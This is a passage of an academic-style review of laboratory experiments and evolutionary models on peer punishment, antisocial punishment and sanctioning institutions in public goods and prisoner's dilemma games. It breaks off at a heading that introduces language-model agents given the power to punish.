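If sanctions create norms, people should behave differently even after the sanctions end. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, tested a related idea using repeated prisoner's dilemmas instead of punishment. Some participants had a 7 in 8 chance of playing another round with the same partner, which made cooperation worthwhile because the partner could retaliate later. Others had only a 1 in 8 chance and more to gain from defecting. Cooperation became common in the first group and rare in the second.

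Everyone then played one-off games with people whose earlier behaviour they did not know. When they could share money with a passive recipient, participants from the cooperative setting gave away 22.7 percent and those from the uncooperative setting 9.5 percent. In an online version, where the recipients had not played the earlier games, the figures were 27.4 and 16.5 percent. In a separate experiment, people from the cooperative setting were also more likely to pay to punish someone who had been selfish towards a third person. There was some evidence that people from the uncooperative setting punished cooperators more. If that finding is correct, a short time under bad incentives can produce a mild form of the antisocial punishment seen in Athens or Muscat, without any difference in national culture.

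Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017), in *From good institutions to good norms*, tested the effect of punishment more directly. Their 516 participants played a repeated public goods game either with a central authority that punished low contributors or with no punishment. Those who had played under the authority later gave more to a stranger, but they were not significantly more willing to punish selfishness, except indirectly through their greater generosity. Similarly, in a survey of 707 Americans, people with more confidence in the police and courts gave slightly more but did not punish more.

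The researchers interpret this as a habit of giving that carries over into new situations. If participants had instead come to believe that everyone ought to contribute, they should also have become more willing to punish people who did not. The two experiments had different results on enforcement. One possible reason is that players in the repeated dilemmas had to discipline defectors themselves, by refusing to cooperate with them, whereas the central authority disciplined people in the other experiment. If so, outside enforcement may make people more generous without preparing them to enforce cooperation themselves once it ends.

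Both experiments measured behaviour only minutes after the incentives ended. Peysakhovich and Rand also had no neutral group, so part of the gap may exist because bad incentives made people meaner. Neither result shows that a norm would last for months, or that it would persist after people met others who did not share it.

### Starting with people who give little

To show that punishment can create a norm of cooperation from nothing, an experiment would need a population in which few people contribute, expect others to contribute, or condemn those who don't. Researchers would give randomly chosen groups the power to punish, and contributions and earnings would have to rise in those groups. To count as a new norm, the change would also have to last after the punishment ended, and people would have to start condemning those who don't contribute. None of the experiments above meets this standard,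 because the migration experiment began with eleven committed punishers and most of the others took place among students in fairly cooperative societies.

In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) formed groups without a cooperative minority. They had Swedish students play four ordinary rounds, then put the four lowest contributors in each session into one group and the four highest into another. The low contributors had given 3.3 of their 10 tokens on average and the high contributors 8.7. The new groups played under rules that set a minimum contribution. Members could pay one token to check a randomly chosen person. Anyone caught below the minimum paid a fine, and the person who caught them received three tokens.

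With a high minimum contribution and a large fine, groups of low contributors gave 7.7 tokens in the final round and groups of high contributors gave 8.0, and both kinds of group earned the same. With weak rules, they gave 1.9 and 3.9 tokens respectively. Strong sanctions produced cooperation without a cooperative minority to lead it, which counts against the claim that punishment achieves nothing without prior norms. But this result only applies to a well-designed institution, in which the rules defined the offence, the fines were automatic and fell only on offenders, and nobody paid to impose them.

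Low contributors did not build such an institution for themselves. When groups started with weak rules and could vote to strengthen them, high contributors raised the fine at almost every opportunity, while low contributors mostly refused. The low contributors earned 13.3 tokens a round, but later earned 16.9 under strong rules. Eriksson and Strimling think people are reluctant to make their own habits punishable. But the votes came before anyone had played under strong rules, so low contributors may not have known how well they would do under them. In the migration experiment, participants could see the other group's results. When Gürerk told new participants how earlier groups had fared, they were less reluctant to join the punishing group and reached full cooperation faster.

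Strong rules did not visibly create a habit of contributing either. In the last four rounds, with no institution, the low contributors gave about 2 tokens. However, they had spent only four rounds under strong rules, and in some sessions a period of weak rules came in between. Their low contributions also do not show that they had no norms to begin with.

### The same choice in Istanbul

The migration experiment has been run at least once in a place where people often punished cooperators. Gürdal, Gürerk and Yahşi (2021), in *Culture and prevalence of sanctioning institutions*, ran it in Germany and Turkey. At first, people in the two countries differed somewhat in which group they chose and how much they gave, but the sanctioning group clearly won in both, and people moved, contributed and sanctioned in very similar ways. In the sixteen-city experiment, by contrast, where people could not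 choose whether to have punishment, it raised contributions in Istanbul by only 1.7 tokens.

Choice may have helped because cooperative people could find each other, as they did in Germany. It also lets cooperators protect themselves by leaving if they are punished for contributing, an option they lacked in the sixteen cities. Antisocial punishers then lose both their target and that person's contributions.

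Turkey, though, has a high civic norms score and showed almost no antisocial punishment in the later one-round game, so it is not a clean test of weak norms. The order of play may also have affected the original Istanbul result. In *The seeds of success*, Gürdal, Torul and Yahşi (2025) returned to Istanbul with a different design and drew attention to the effect of playing first without punishment. They also found that groups gave very different amounts at the start and that these differences persisted.

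Lo Iacono and colleagues planned to include laboratories in Abu Dhabi, Santiago and New York but had to drop all three because of the pandemic. Abu Dhabi would have been especially useful because Muscat and Riyadh, two of the three cities with the most antisocial punishment, are in neighbouring countries. Athens or Samara would be an even harder test, since Greece and Russia both have weak civic norms and a record of punishing cooperators.

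## Rules on who may punish whom

The Swedish experiment raises the possibility that good rules can make up for missing norms. Whether they can depends on what goes wrong without those norms. People take revenge on those who punish them, and punishers choose the wrong targets. Those punished may not understand why, and punishment may be too rare or too light to make contributing profitable. Researchers have tested rules that affect each of these problems, and some of the rules fix one problem while making another worse.

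### Revenge against punishers

In the standard game, nobody learns who punished them. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a stage after the usual punishment in which members learned who had punished them and could pay to punish only those people in return. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups without punishment. In a first draft of the study, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, contributions fell about as fast as they did without punishment, in both fixed and changing groups.

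Group members can use a second punishment stage to take revenge, but also to punish people who punished contributors or let free riders off. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, separated these uses by varying what people could see. At the University of Rennes, 120 students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with the same payoffs and punishment prices as in Zurich. Each version of the game had six groups.

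| What members learned about who punished whom | Punishment stages per round | Average contribution (of 20) | Points assigned per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| Only who had punished them | 2 | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| Only who had punished others | 2 | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| Everything | 2 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Everything | 5 | 9.9 | 4.1 |

Contributions were less than half as high as in the standard game when people could see only who had punished them, but about the same when they could see only who had punished others. The second stage therefore lowered contributions through revenge. Members who could not identify their own punishers still tried to retaliate, apparently by guessing that whoever punished others most had also punished them.

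With five punishment stages, some rounds turned into feuds. In one, a member who had contributed 12 tokens assigned five points to a member who had contributed nothing. The free rider responded with one point, and they continued until the contributor had assigned ten points and the free rider three. Before punishment, the contributor had 20.8 tokens and the free rider 32.8. At the experiment's prices, they would have finished with about −0.4 and −3 tokens if nobody else punished either of them. On average, members of the five-stage groups earned less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

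Hiding punishers' identities removes most of this revenge. The sixteen-city experiment also hid them, but people in Athens and Muscat still punished contributors heavily. Anonymity protects punishers whether they punish free riders or contributors, so it cannot replace a norm about whom to punish. How much protection punishers need may also depend on norms. Hopfensitz and Reuben (2005) found that anger leads people to retaliate when others punish them, and that guilt makes them less likely to. People who feel no guilt about free riding are presumably the most likely to retaliate.

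### Votes on whom to punish

A group can deal with misdirected punishment directly by forbidding members to punish certain people. In *Who to punish?*, Ertan, Page and Putterman (2009) let groups decide which members could be punished. An earlier version, *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?*, describes the design. At Brown University in the United States, 160 students played 30 rounds in groups of four. They held separate votes on whether members could punish people who gave less than, exactly, or more than the group average. Half the groups voted three times, after first trying the game with and without punishment. The rest voted five times, starting before they had played at all. Before each later vote, students saw which rules all four groups in their session had chosen and how much those groups had contributed and earned.

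None of the 160 group votes allowed punishment of above-average contributors. In 98 votes, groups allowed punishment of below-average contributors only, and in 56 they banned all punishment. The other six votes allowed punishment of average contributors, and four of those also allowed punishment of below-average contributors. At first, more groups banned all punishment than allowed any, but by the final vote nearly all allowed punishment of below-average contributors.

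Of the students' 640 individual ballots, 111 favoured allowing punishment of high contributors, and low contributors were more likely to cast such ballots. Majority rule kept this minority from getting its way. If a fifth of voters support such a measure and vote independently, it wins a majority in fewer than 3 percent of groups of four, compared with 31 percent if half support it. The same voting rule might therefore do much less good in a population where many people want to punish contributors.

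The three-vote groups had already played three rounds in which anyone could punish anyone. In those rounds, 28 percent of punishments hit above-average contributors, and each extra dollar they gave was associated with about 38 cents more punishment. Later, 17 of these 20 groups limited punishment to members who gave no more than the average, and 14 of the 17 then contributed more than they had under unrestricted punishment. They also earned more. Ertan and colleagues found that when two members gave different amounts, the one who gave less earned more in 72 percent of pairs under unrestricted punishment and in 35 percent under the restricted rule. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the groups played the unrestricted rounds first and played only three of them.

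The restriction prevents the worst targeting mistakes and makes the reason for a punishment clearer, since people can lose money only for giving too little. It also worked because members voted on a general rule and then punished as individuals. *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game* tested votes on individual punishments instead, and reports that contributions were highest when one person could decide to punish, lower when a majority had to agree, and lowest when everyone did. Members often failed to agree, so free riders probably escaped punishment. Requiring agreement in each case protects contributors but weakens the incentive to give.

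### A single punisher

Giving only one person the power to punish is another way to avoid both feuds and deadlock. Nobody else can then punish in revenge, and free riders don't get excessive punishment from several members at once. The punisher also can't leave the work to others, which removes the second-order free-rider problem. *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* found that people in this position punished enough to sustain cooperation.

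How the punisher is chosen also matters. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, compared monitors elected by the group with monitors chosen at random. The participants were 1,543 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives in Uganda, according to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011). They played a version of the public goods game and responded more to the authority of an elected monitor. A fine is presumably easier to accept as the group's judgement if the group chose the person who imposes it.

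In *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, Grossman and Baldassarri combined experiments of this kind with observational data on 1,541 farmers from 50 communities. They found that central authorities from within the community increased cooperation. This suggests that enforcers can come from within the community, unlike New York's traffic officers, who were outsiders to the diplomats.

Whether a central punisher helps depends on who holds the role, though, as the antisocial leaders in Ethiopia suggest. An election may keep such people out, but only if voters recognise them and object to them. The Ugandan farmers had experience of working together in cooperatives, so the results may not generalise to elections among people who have no shared norms.

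### Punishing the punishers

A group can let punishers discipline one another instead of trusting one person to punish. Denant-Boemont and colleagues describe an experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues in which members learned how much of each person's punishment went to high and low contributors, but not who the targets were, and could then punish in response. People who had punished high contributors received the most punishment, and both contributions and earnings were higher than without this extra stage. However, people who had punished low contributors also received more punishment than those who had not.

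Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025), in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, tested the idea with 254 students in Newcastle, Britain, and 262 in Sonipat, India. Two players each had 40 points and could send 16 to the other, and the experimenters tripled any points sent. Each player earned 72 points if both sent and 40 if neither did. If only one player sent points, that player ended up with 24 and the other, the defector, with 88. Observers with no stake in the outcome could then pay one point to take three from a player. Some pairs had one observer and others had three. In a third version, the three observers could also punish each other for how they had punished the players.

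Without punishment, a player whose partner cooperates gains 16 points by defecting. The table shows how much of that gain was left after the observers' punishments, along with the share of players who cooperated.

| Observers | Gain from defecting, Britain | Cooperation, Britain | Gain from defecting, India | Cooperation, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.8 | 67% | 12.2 | 47% |
| Three | −2.0 | 81% | 0.9 | 55% |
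| Three who could punish each other | −6.4 | 63% | 7.6 | 58% |

Once observers could punish each other, defecting against a cooperator became a losing choice in Britain but not in India. Students in both countries often punished observers who had been more lenient than they were towards a defector who exploited a cooperator (55 percent of cases in Britain and 61 percent in India). But British students punished observers who had been harsher than they were on cooperators in 45 to 48 percent of cases, compared with only 26 to 30 percent for Indian students.

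This rule discourages observers from punishing the wrong people and from leaving punishment to others. But it depends on observers agreeing about what their colleagues should have done. India has weaker civic norms than Britain by the usual index, though the researchers chose the countries based on the historical strength of extended family ties. In the version where students in Sonipat could not punish each other, they almost removed the gain from defecting. The gain was larger in the version where they could. With about 20 groups in each version, that difference may be chance, but there is no sign that the extra stage helped. So this rule seems to strengthen whatever norms the punishers already have.

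Even in Britain, the three cooperation rates did not differ significantly, despite the better incentive. The players decided only once, so they could not learn from experience that defecting no longer benefited them. They also still had to trust their partner to cooperate, because defecting remained the better choice for anyone who expected their partner to defect. In Newcastle, defecting in that situation was worth 9.4 points even when observers could punish each other.

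### Paying people to punish

The observers in that experiment lost money whenever they punished. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that paying observers to punish can weaken the incentive to cooperate. In their experiment, one person received $20 and chose whether to keep it all or split it equally with someone else. A third person could then take $5 or $10 from the first, and in some versions received a bonus for doing so.

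In a one-shot game with 950 participants, people shared less often when they faced a paid punisher than when there was no punisher. Unpaid punishers made no difference. In a second experiment, 668 people played for 12 rounds, and the researchers could see what the punishers did.

| | Unpaid punishers | Paid punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Punished someone who kept everything | 51% | 72% |
| Punished someone who shared equally | 8% | 23% |

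If each punishment took away $10, then at these rates a person who kept everything would have earned $5.70 more than one who shared when the punisher was unpaid, and $5.10 more when the punisher was paid. Paying punishers therefore made selfishness slightly less profitable, yet people shared less. The decline began in the first round with paid punishers, before they had punished anyone.

Alam and Rai argue that paying punishers obscures why they punish. When punishers lose money by punishing, the target can infer that they object to selfishness. If they profit instead, the target can't tell whether they care about fairness or just want the bonus, and so can't count on avoiding punishment by sharing. To test whether experience could remove this doubt, the researchers had a program punish every selfish choice and no fair one. People then ended up with $10 whatever they did, so sharing cost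 them nothing. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but people who believed their punisher was paid still shared less than those who believed theirs was unpaid.

A change in the rules worked better than experience. When the instructions said that punishers could take money only from someone who had kept everything, sharing rose in both versions. It rose most with paid punishers, which removed the harm done by payment. People could have shared more because they learned from the new rule that sharing was the right thing to do, or because it guaranteed that nobody would punish them for sharing, so the result doesn't quite prove that the message was the problem. Either way, paid enforcement seems to need a clear limit on its targets. The Swedish experiment, where members also earned money for catching offenders, had such a limit.

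### Making every contribution count

Under all these rules, a member who gives less while others give the same still earns more before punishment. Fatas and Mateu removed this incentive in their second game. In both games, students in Valencia started each round with 50 units of experimental money. In the standard game, each unit contributed paid half a unit to each of the four members. In the second, a weakest-link game, each member received twice the lowest contribution in the group. If everyone else gives 50, a member who cuts their contribution from 50 to 40 earns 105 instead of 100 in the standard game, but 90 in the weakest-link game.

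Each group played 20 rounds without punishment and then 20 with it. The table gives the size of the project and the gain in earnings as percentages of the maximum, and antisocial punishment as the percentage of opportunities that people used.

| | Standard game | Weakest-link game |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shared project, without punishment | 41 | 53 |
| Size of the shared project, with punishment | 60 | 83 |
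| Gain in earnings from cooperation, without punishment | 41 | 46 |
| Gain in earnings from cooperation, with punishment | 18 | 69 |
| Antisocial punishment | 33 | 8 |

Punishment enlarged the project in both games, but in the standard game it cost more than the extra cooperation was worth, and 11 of 15 groups ended up poorer. In the weakest-link game, 11 of 14 groups ended up richer. The main difference was that people punished contributors much less in the weakest-link game, while punishment of low contributors did not differ significantly between the games. The researchers argue that the weakest-link game was not simply easier, because without punishment the project began at 17 percent of its maximum size, compared with 50 percent in the standard game.

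The new payoffs fixed the weak incentive, and most of the misdirected punishment disappeared too, possibly because low contributors gained nothing from others' generosity and so had no advantage to protect. In the standard game, people who had given more than the others gave less in the next round, while in the weakest-link game they kept their contributions steady and waited for the others to catch up.

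Here, design did seem to make up for weak norms. Outside the laboratory, though, the same students would face payoffs closer to the standard ones when managing a forest or paying taxes. An organisation can imitate a weakest-link game, for example by tying everyone's bonus to the least productive member of a team, but then one person who can't or won't contribute ruins the result for everyone.

### Who chooses the rules and who runs them

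Researchers wrote most of these rules and made sure that everyone followed them. Outside the laboratory, a group has to choose its own rules and find people to run them honestly. The regress objection is that both tasks may require the same norms the rules were supposed to replace, in which case good design would only shift the need for those norms to choosing and running the rules.

People sometimes choose badly. In another experiment, Alam and Rai asked 399 people in the recipient's position to choose which kind of punisher to play with, and told them to aim for the highest earnings. Of these, 42.5 percent chose a paid punisher, 24.5 percent chose an unpaid one, and 33 percent chose none. Recipients tended to choose paid punishers who could inflict severe punishment, and so earned about 20 percent less than they would have with no punisher. The low contributors in the Swedish experiment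 also chose badly when they voted against stronger rules.

Still, choosing a good rule may take less public spirit than following one. Ertan and colleagues point out that punishing high contributors harms selfish people as well as cooperative ones, because everyone gains from what high contributors give. A selfish voter therefore has good reason to ban it. Unlike punishers, voters also don't pay for each decision, and a rule needs only a majority to pass. The Brown students improved their rules over several votes as they saw how other groups were doing.

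Some groups outside the usual rich Western samples have also chosen well. When participants in Istanbul could choose between groups, most joined the one with sanctions, and the Ugandan farmers cooperated more under monitors they had elected. In *Building the Leviathan*, participants could hand their power to punish to others, and cooperation held up when they concentrated that power voluntarily. These cases show that people can set up useful authorities without a planner telling them whom to trust. However, none of the cases clearly involves weak norms. Turkey scores high on civic norms, the farmers already belonged to cooperatives, and researchers had designed the options in every case. A more direct test would be to repeat the Brown vote in a city where many people punish contributors.

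The objection is harder to answer when applied to enforcing the rules. At Brown, the software displayed a fixed zero wherever the rules forbade punishment, so nobody could break them, and it reported every contribution accurately. The Ethiopian forest groups had to rely on conditional cooperators to catch offenders. New York could use outsiders to police the diplomats, but most groups can't. A computer can also enforce a rule whatever the group's norms are, but only if it can record what each person contributed, which it could not have done in the forest.

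## Evolutionary models in which defectors can punish cooperators

Groups may need norms to use sanctions well, but experiments can't show where those norms come from, because every participant arrives with some idea of what deserves punishment. Evolutionary models can start without any such idea. In these models, each player follows a fixed strategy, such as contributing and punishing anyone who doesn't. Strategies that earn more become more common, because people imitate success or because successful individuals leave more offspring. Occasionally a player switches to a random strategy, which modellers call mutation. The results depend heavily on which strategies the modeller allows, and most early models left out players who punish cooperators.

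### Enforcing any rule at all

Boyd and Richerson (1992) argued in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that if enough people punish those who break a rule, people do better by following it, whatever the rule is. In the sixteen-city experiment, if each of the other three members assigned two points to anyone who broke a rule, the offender would lose 18 tokens, so people would follow any rule that cost them less than 18. That includes a rule to contribute all 20 tokens, which costs 12 on balance, but also a rule to throw away 15 tokens every round, which helps nobody. A rule against contributing would be the easiest to enforce, because people save money by following it. Once everyone obeys, nobody has to pay for punishment, so a harmful rule can last as long as a useful one.

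This argument applies to rules that most people already enforce. Someone who contributes and assigns two points to each of three defectors spends 6 tokens on top of the 12, and gets nothing back unless the others change. According to Henrich and Boyd (2001), the 1992 paper also found that even where punishing benefits the punisher, it may spread at first but can become only modestly common.

### Letting everyone punish

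Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) showed in *Via Freedom to Coercion* how punishment could get started if people can stay out of the shared project. Those who stay out, called loners, receive a small fixed payoff. Without punishment, the population cycles, because defectors do best when most people cooperate, loners when most defect, and cooperators when most stay out. Cooperators who punish defectors can stop the cycle, because defectors no longer gain by exploiting them.

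In that model, the only punishers were cooperators who punished defectors. *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) let cooperators, defectors and loners each punish any of the three types, which gave 24 strategies instead of four. Over 100,000 random choices of payoffs, cooperation averaged 34 percent without punishment, 87 percent with the four original strategies, and 34 percent with all 24.

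Punishment stopped helping because every type could use it to protect itself. Loners who punished cooperators kept cooperators from taking over, and defectors who punished loners kept loners from taking over, so the cycle continued. On average, 40 percent of players punished cooperators and 41 percent punished defectors. Stronger punishment did not help either. Cooperation rose above 65 percent only when punishment did very little damage (0.11 on average, compared with 7.45 across all the payoffs tried).

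This model comes close to testing the third claim about norms, that punishment brings no gain without them. Mutation is as likely to create players who punish cooperators as players who punish defectors, so the population starts with no shared view of whom to punish. Punishment then brings no gain, as the claim implies, at least in this model.

The loners are the least convincing part, because it is odd that people who want nothing to do with a project would give up some of their own payoff to punish its contributors. There may be political parallels, though. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) compares such loners to a public that does not punish anti-democratic behaviour and penalises anyone who does punish it. Rand and Nowak also found some support for this behaviour in online experiments, where people who stayed out when they could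 gave less when they had to take part, and punished high contributors more. But in later experiments with a more diverse group of participants, loners mostly avoided punishing anyone, and free riders did most of the punishing of cooperators.

In *Leaving the loners alone*, García and Traulsen (2012) removed loners from the punishment stage, so they could neither punish nor be punished. According to *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, by Hauser, Nowak and Rand, evolution then favoured cooperation again, even though defectors could still punish cooperators. Hauser and colleagues showed that exempting loners has this effect only if mutation is rare. When players often try strategies at random, about as many players punish cooperators as punish defectors, and the two effects cancel out. If loners are exempt, punishment then makes cooperation less common, probably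 because only players who join the project lose payoff by punishing or being punished.

Letting people interact mainly with neighbours or within small groups often helps cooperation, but it does not solve the problem of antisocial punishment. Hauser and colleagues cite a 2010 model by Rand and three co-authors in which players on a grid met only their neighbours, and antisocial punishment stopped cooperators from spreading into a population of defectors. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, found that antisocial punishment also made punishment much less effective in populations divided into groups.

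These models underestimate how cooperative people are. When Rand and Nowak made participation compulsory in their model, as it was in the sixteen-city experiment, defectors who punish cooperators were always the most common type. Yet students in Boston contributed 18 of their 20 tokens in that experiment. Rand and Nowak conclude that human preferences must have evolved in circumstances somewhat different from those in the laboratory. A simpler explanation is that the students already had norms about whom to punish, which the models leave out.

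### Two tipping points

A small model, made here only for illustration, shows how much antisocial punishment matters. People from a large population meet in random groups of four and play with the payoffs from the sixteen-city experiments. A share x of them contribute everything, at a net cost of 12 tokens, and punish every defector they meet. The rest contribute nothing. Each punisher assigns s points to each target, and each point costs the punisher one token and the target three. Cooperators and defectors receive the same amount on average from other people's contributions, so their average payoffs differ only because of the cost of contributing and the losses from punishment.

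Suppose first that defectors never punish. A cooperator meets 3(1 − x) defectors on average and spends s tokens on each, so contributing and punishing together cost 12 + 3s(1 − x). A defector meets 3x cooperators and loses 3s tokens to each, or 9sx in total. Cooperation pays if the defector loses more:

$$9sx > 12 + 3s(1-x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x > \frac{1}{s} + \frac{1}{4}$$

Now suppose that defectors punish cooperators equally hard. Each cooperator loses a further 9s(1 − x) tokens, and each defector spends 3sx on punishing. The condition becomes

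$$12sx > 12 + 12s(1-x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2s}$$

| Points per target | Cooperators needed if defectors never punish | Cooperators needed if defectors punish equally |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| Limit as points increase | 25% | 50% |

If cooperators make up 55 percent of the population and s is 4, a cooperator loses 17.4 tokens and a defector 19.8 when only cooperators punish. Because cooperators lose less, cooperation spreads until everyone cooperates. When defectors punish too, a cooperator in the same population loses 33.6 tokens and a defector 26.4, so cooperation dies out.

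Stronger punishment lowers the first threshold towards a quarter, because a minority of cooperators can make up for their small numbers by punishing harder. It never lowers the second threshold below a half, because defectors also punish harder and the larger side wins. Even if each punishment point removed nine tokens instead of three, the second limit would stay at a half, although the first would fall to a tenth. Giving everyone in a group more power to punish therefore helps whichever side is already in the majority, much as the amplifier reading would predict.

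Tipping points might also help explain why the sixteen cities fell into two clusters. But real participants can give any amount and change their minds during the game, so this is only a possibility.

The model also assumes that everyone keeps paying to punish. A cooperator who stops punishing saves 3s(1 − x) tokens, which is the second-order free-rider problem. Defectors have the same problem, since each would rather leave the punishing of cooperators to other defectors. If all defectors stopped punishing, the threshold at four points would fall from 62.5 to 50 percent. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) examines this in a model where players on a grid form overlapping groups of five. In that model, defectors who don't pay to punish can make the punishment of defectors effective again.

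### Knowing who punishes what

In the models so far, players act without knowing how the people they meet will punish. Hilbe and Traulsen (2012), in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders*, give donors some of this information. In their game, a donor can pay to give a benefit b to a recipient, who can then pay γ to punish the donor. Recipients may punish donors who refuse to help, donors who help, both or neither. With probability λ, the donor knows the recipient's reputation for punishing. Some donors are opportunists, who help a recipient known to punish only refusals and refuse to help one known to do anything else.

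Consider a recipient who punishes refusals and meets an opportunist who refuses when in doubt. With probability λ the opportunist knows the recipient's reputation and helps, so the recipient gains b. Otherwise the opportunist refuses and the recipient pays γ to punish. A reputation for punishing refusals is therefore worth having if

$$\lambda b > (1-\lambda)\gamma \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda > \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+b}$$

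which matches Hilbe and Traulsen's condition for large populations. With their values, a benefit of 4 and a punishment cost of 1, donors need to know the recipient's reputation at least 20 percent of the time. Above that level, simulated recipients switched almost immediately to punishing only those who refused to help, even if nobody had done so at first. Antisocial punishment became unattractive because opportunists don't help people who are known for it.

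Hilbe and Traulsen doubt the implication of Boyd and Richerson's title that punishment can turn any behaviour into a common norm, because they argue that self-interested people will stop punishing helpful acts that benefit them. The two arguments are partly about different situations. Boyd and Richerson argue that a rule can last once most people enforce it, while Hilbe and Traulsen ask which rules will spread when people can build a reputation. A harmful rule could still survive where punishment is anonymous, or where its enforcers gain nothing from the behaviour they forbid.

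Hilbe and Traulsen's result supports the view that punishment can create cooperation, because both cooperation and punishment of defectors can evolve in a population that starts with neither. The support is weaker for large groups, where people need to know more about each other's reputations for punishment to evolve. Hilbe and Traulsen suggest that this may be why most large societies rely on central authorities.

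Reputation also requires people to see who punishes whom, which makes revenge possible. In the model, well-aimed punishment survives even if every target retaliates and the punisher loses as much as the target, though by the formula above donors would need to know reputations about 43 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. But in the Rennes experiment, revenge lowered contributions when members could see everyone's punishments, so the model probably underestimates how much people care about revenge for its own sake.

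Reputation has also supported cooperation in models with loners. In *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (2021), reputation and punishment together produced high cooperation, as long as loners did not have a worse reputation than defectors. When players adjusted their behaviour to others' reputations, antisocial punishment almost disappeared and there was much less need to punish defectors.

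### An outside institution

A group below its tipping point could also bring in an authority to fine defectors. If almost everyone in the small model above is a defector who assigns four points to every cooperator, a lone cooperator who also punishes gives up 12 tokens by contributing, spends 12 on punishing three defectors and loses 36 to their punishment. The authority would have to fine each defector more than 60 tokens to make cooperation more profitable than defection. If it also banned members from punishing each other, a fine of just over 12 would be enough. Where many people punish cooperators, removing the power to punish may therefore help more than a large fine.

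*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that acting against peer punishers can be disastrous. It simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. A quarter of the players only cooperated and a quarter defected. The rest cooperated and paid either to punish defectors or to reward cooperators. An outside institution could fine or subsidise any of these types.

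Fining defectors was the only kind of institutional punishment that reliably raised cooperation. When the institution fined peer punishers, cooperation fell almost to zero, below its level with no institution. Fining both groups worked less well than fining defectors alone. Subsidizing peer punishers raised cooperation, while subsidizing those who only cooperated made almost no difference. More cooperation did not always mean higher total earnings, which were greater with peer rewards than with peer punishment.

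The two results differ because every peer punisher in Nguyen and colleagues' model is a cooperator who punishes only defectors, so fining them hurts cooperators and protects defectors. In a place like Muscat, where participants also punished contributors heavily, the same policy would remove both harmful and useful punishment. An institution that can distinguish the two should fine only people who punish cooperators, which is close to the rule that students at Brown voted for.

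Even the best policy had only a limited effect. In the simulations that Nguyen and colleagues followed over time, cooperation collapsed when peer punishment was weak, whatever the institution did. When peer punishment was strong, fining defectors only slowed the decline, and fewer than a quarter of the players were still cooperating at the end. The fine was 1 point per interaction, while a player gained 2 points by defecting against a cooperator. A larger fine might have reversed the decline.

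Members can also fund punishment jointly. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) treats the punishment fund itself as a public resource. In this model, punishment of defectors evolves and promotes cooperation without the usual additional mechanisms, such as optional participation.

### Competition between institutions

Boyd and Richerson's argument implies that two groups could each be stuck with a different rule. With the sixteen-city payoffs, members earn 32 tokens a round in a group that enforces full contributions and 20 in a group that enforces contributing nothing. Nobody in either group gains by breaking the rule alone. The better rule can still spread if the richer group grows faster, attracts migrants or leads others to copy it, so selection between groups can favour a useful institution that would never have started within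 the poorer group. A fast version of this process occurred in the migration experiment.

Migration can also destroy a good institution if newcomers keep their old habits. In the small model with four points per target, 100 cooperators could absorb up to 59 defectors who punish cooperators. With one more, the share of cooperators would fall to the tipping point of 62.5 percent. To convert 100 such defectors, at least 167 cooperators would have to arrive together rather than one at a time. This problem did not arise in the migration experiment because most newcomers to the sanctioning group raised their contributions as soon as they arrived.

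In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) modelled a single population whose players could pay to support an institution that fined defectors, one that fined contributors, both or neither. If players cannot see which institutions exist, a small group supporting either institution cannot displace the other's supporters, so the outcome depends on the starting mix. The paper's default values imply that supporters of fining defectors must make up about 58 percent of a large population to beat supporters of fining contributors, but only about 28 percent to beat defectors who support no institution. Both figures are close to the limits in the small model, and AI agents may face a similar starting threshold.

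The starting mix mattered less in García and Traulsen's full simulations, where players could also stay out of the project. The population usually passed through a period in which most players stayed out, and so avoided a direct contest. Allowing the antisocial institution reduced cooperation by only about 6 percent.

The outcome changed much more when players could see the institutions before deciding whether to contribute. Some players then became opportunists who contributed only if an institution would fine them for defecting. A supporter of the institution earned 1.3 points. An opportunist earned 2 if at least one of the other four group members supported it and nothing otherwise. If a share y of players are opportunists, the two types earn the same when

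$$1.3 = 2(1-y^4) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y \approx 0.77$$

About 23 percent of players then support the institution, which is enough for 73 percent of groups to have one and cooperate. When an institution needs two supporters instead of one, the share of supporters rises to about 43 percent and cooperation barely changes. The antisocial institution cannot take hold in either case.

Opportunists can also help a population of defectors get past the tipping point. Without an institution, they behave like any other defector and earn the same, even though they would contribute under one. They can therefore become common by chance, and then a few supporters are enough to get most of them to contribute. In Hilbe and Traulsen's model, opportunists similarly spread before anyone punishes. If real populations contain many opportunists, a measure of current contributions will greatly underestimate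 how people would respond to a visible institution.

García and Traulsen assume that an institution always fines the people it is supposed to fine, and they acknowledge that corruption could change the result. An opportunist has no reason to contribute if the enforcers take bribes from defectors or punish contributors as well.

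## Three populations of language-model agents given the same power to punish

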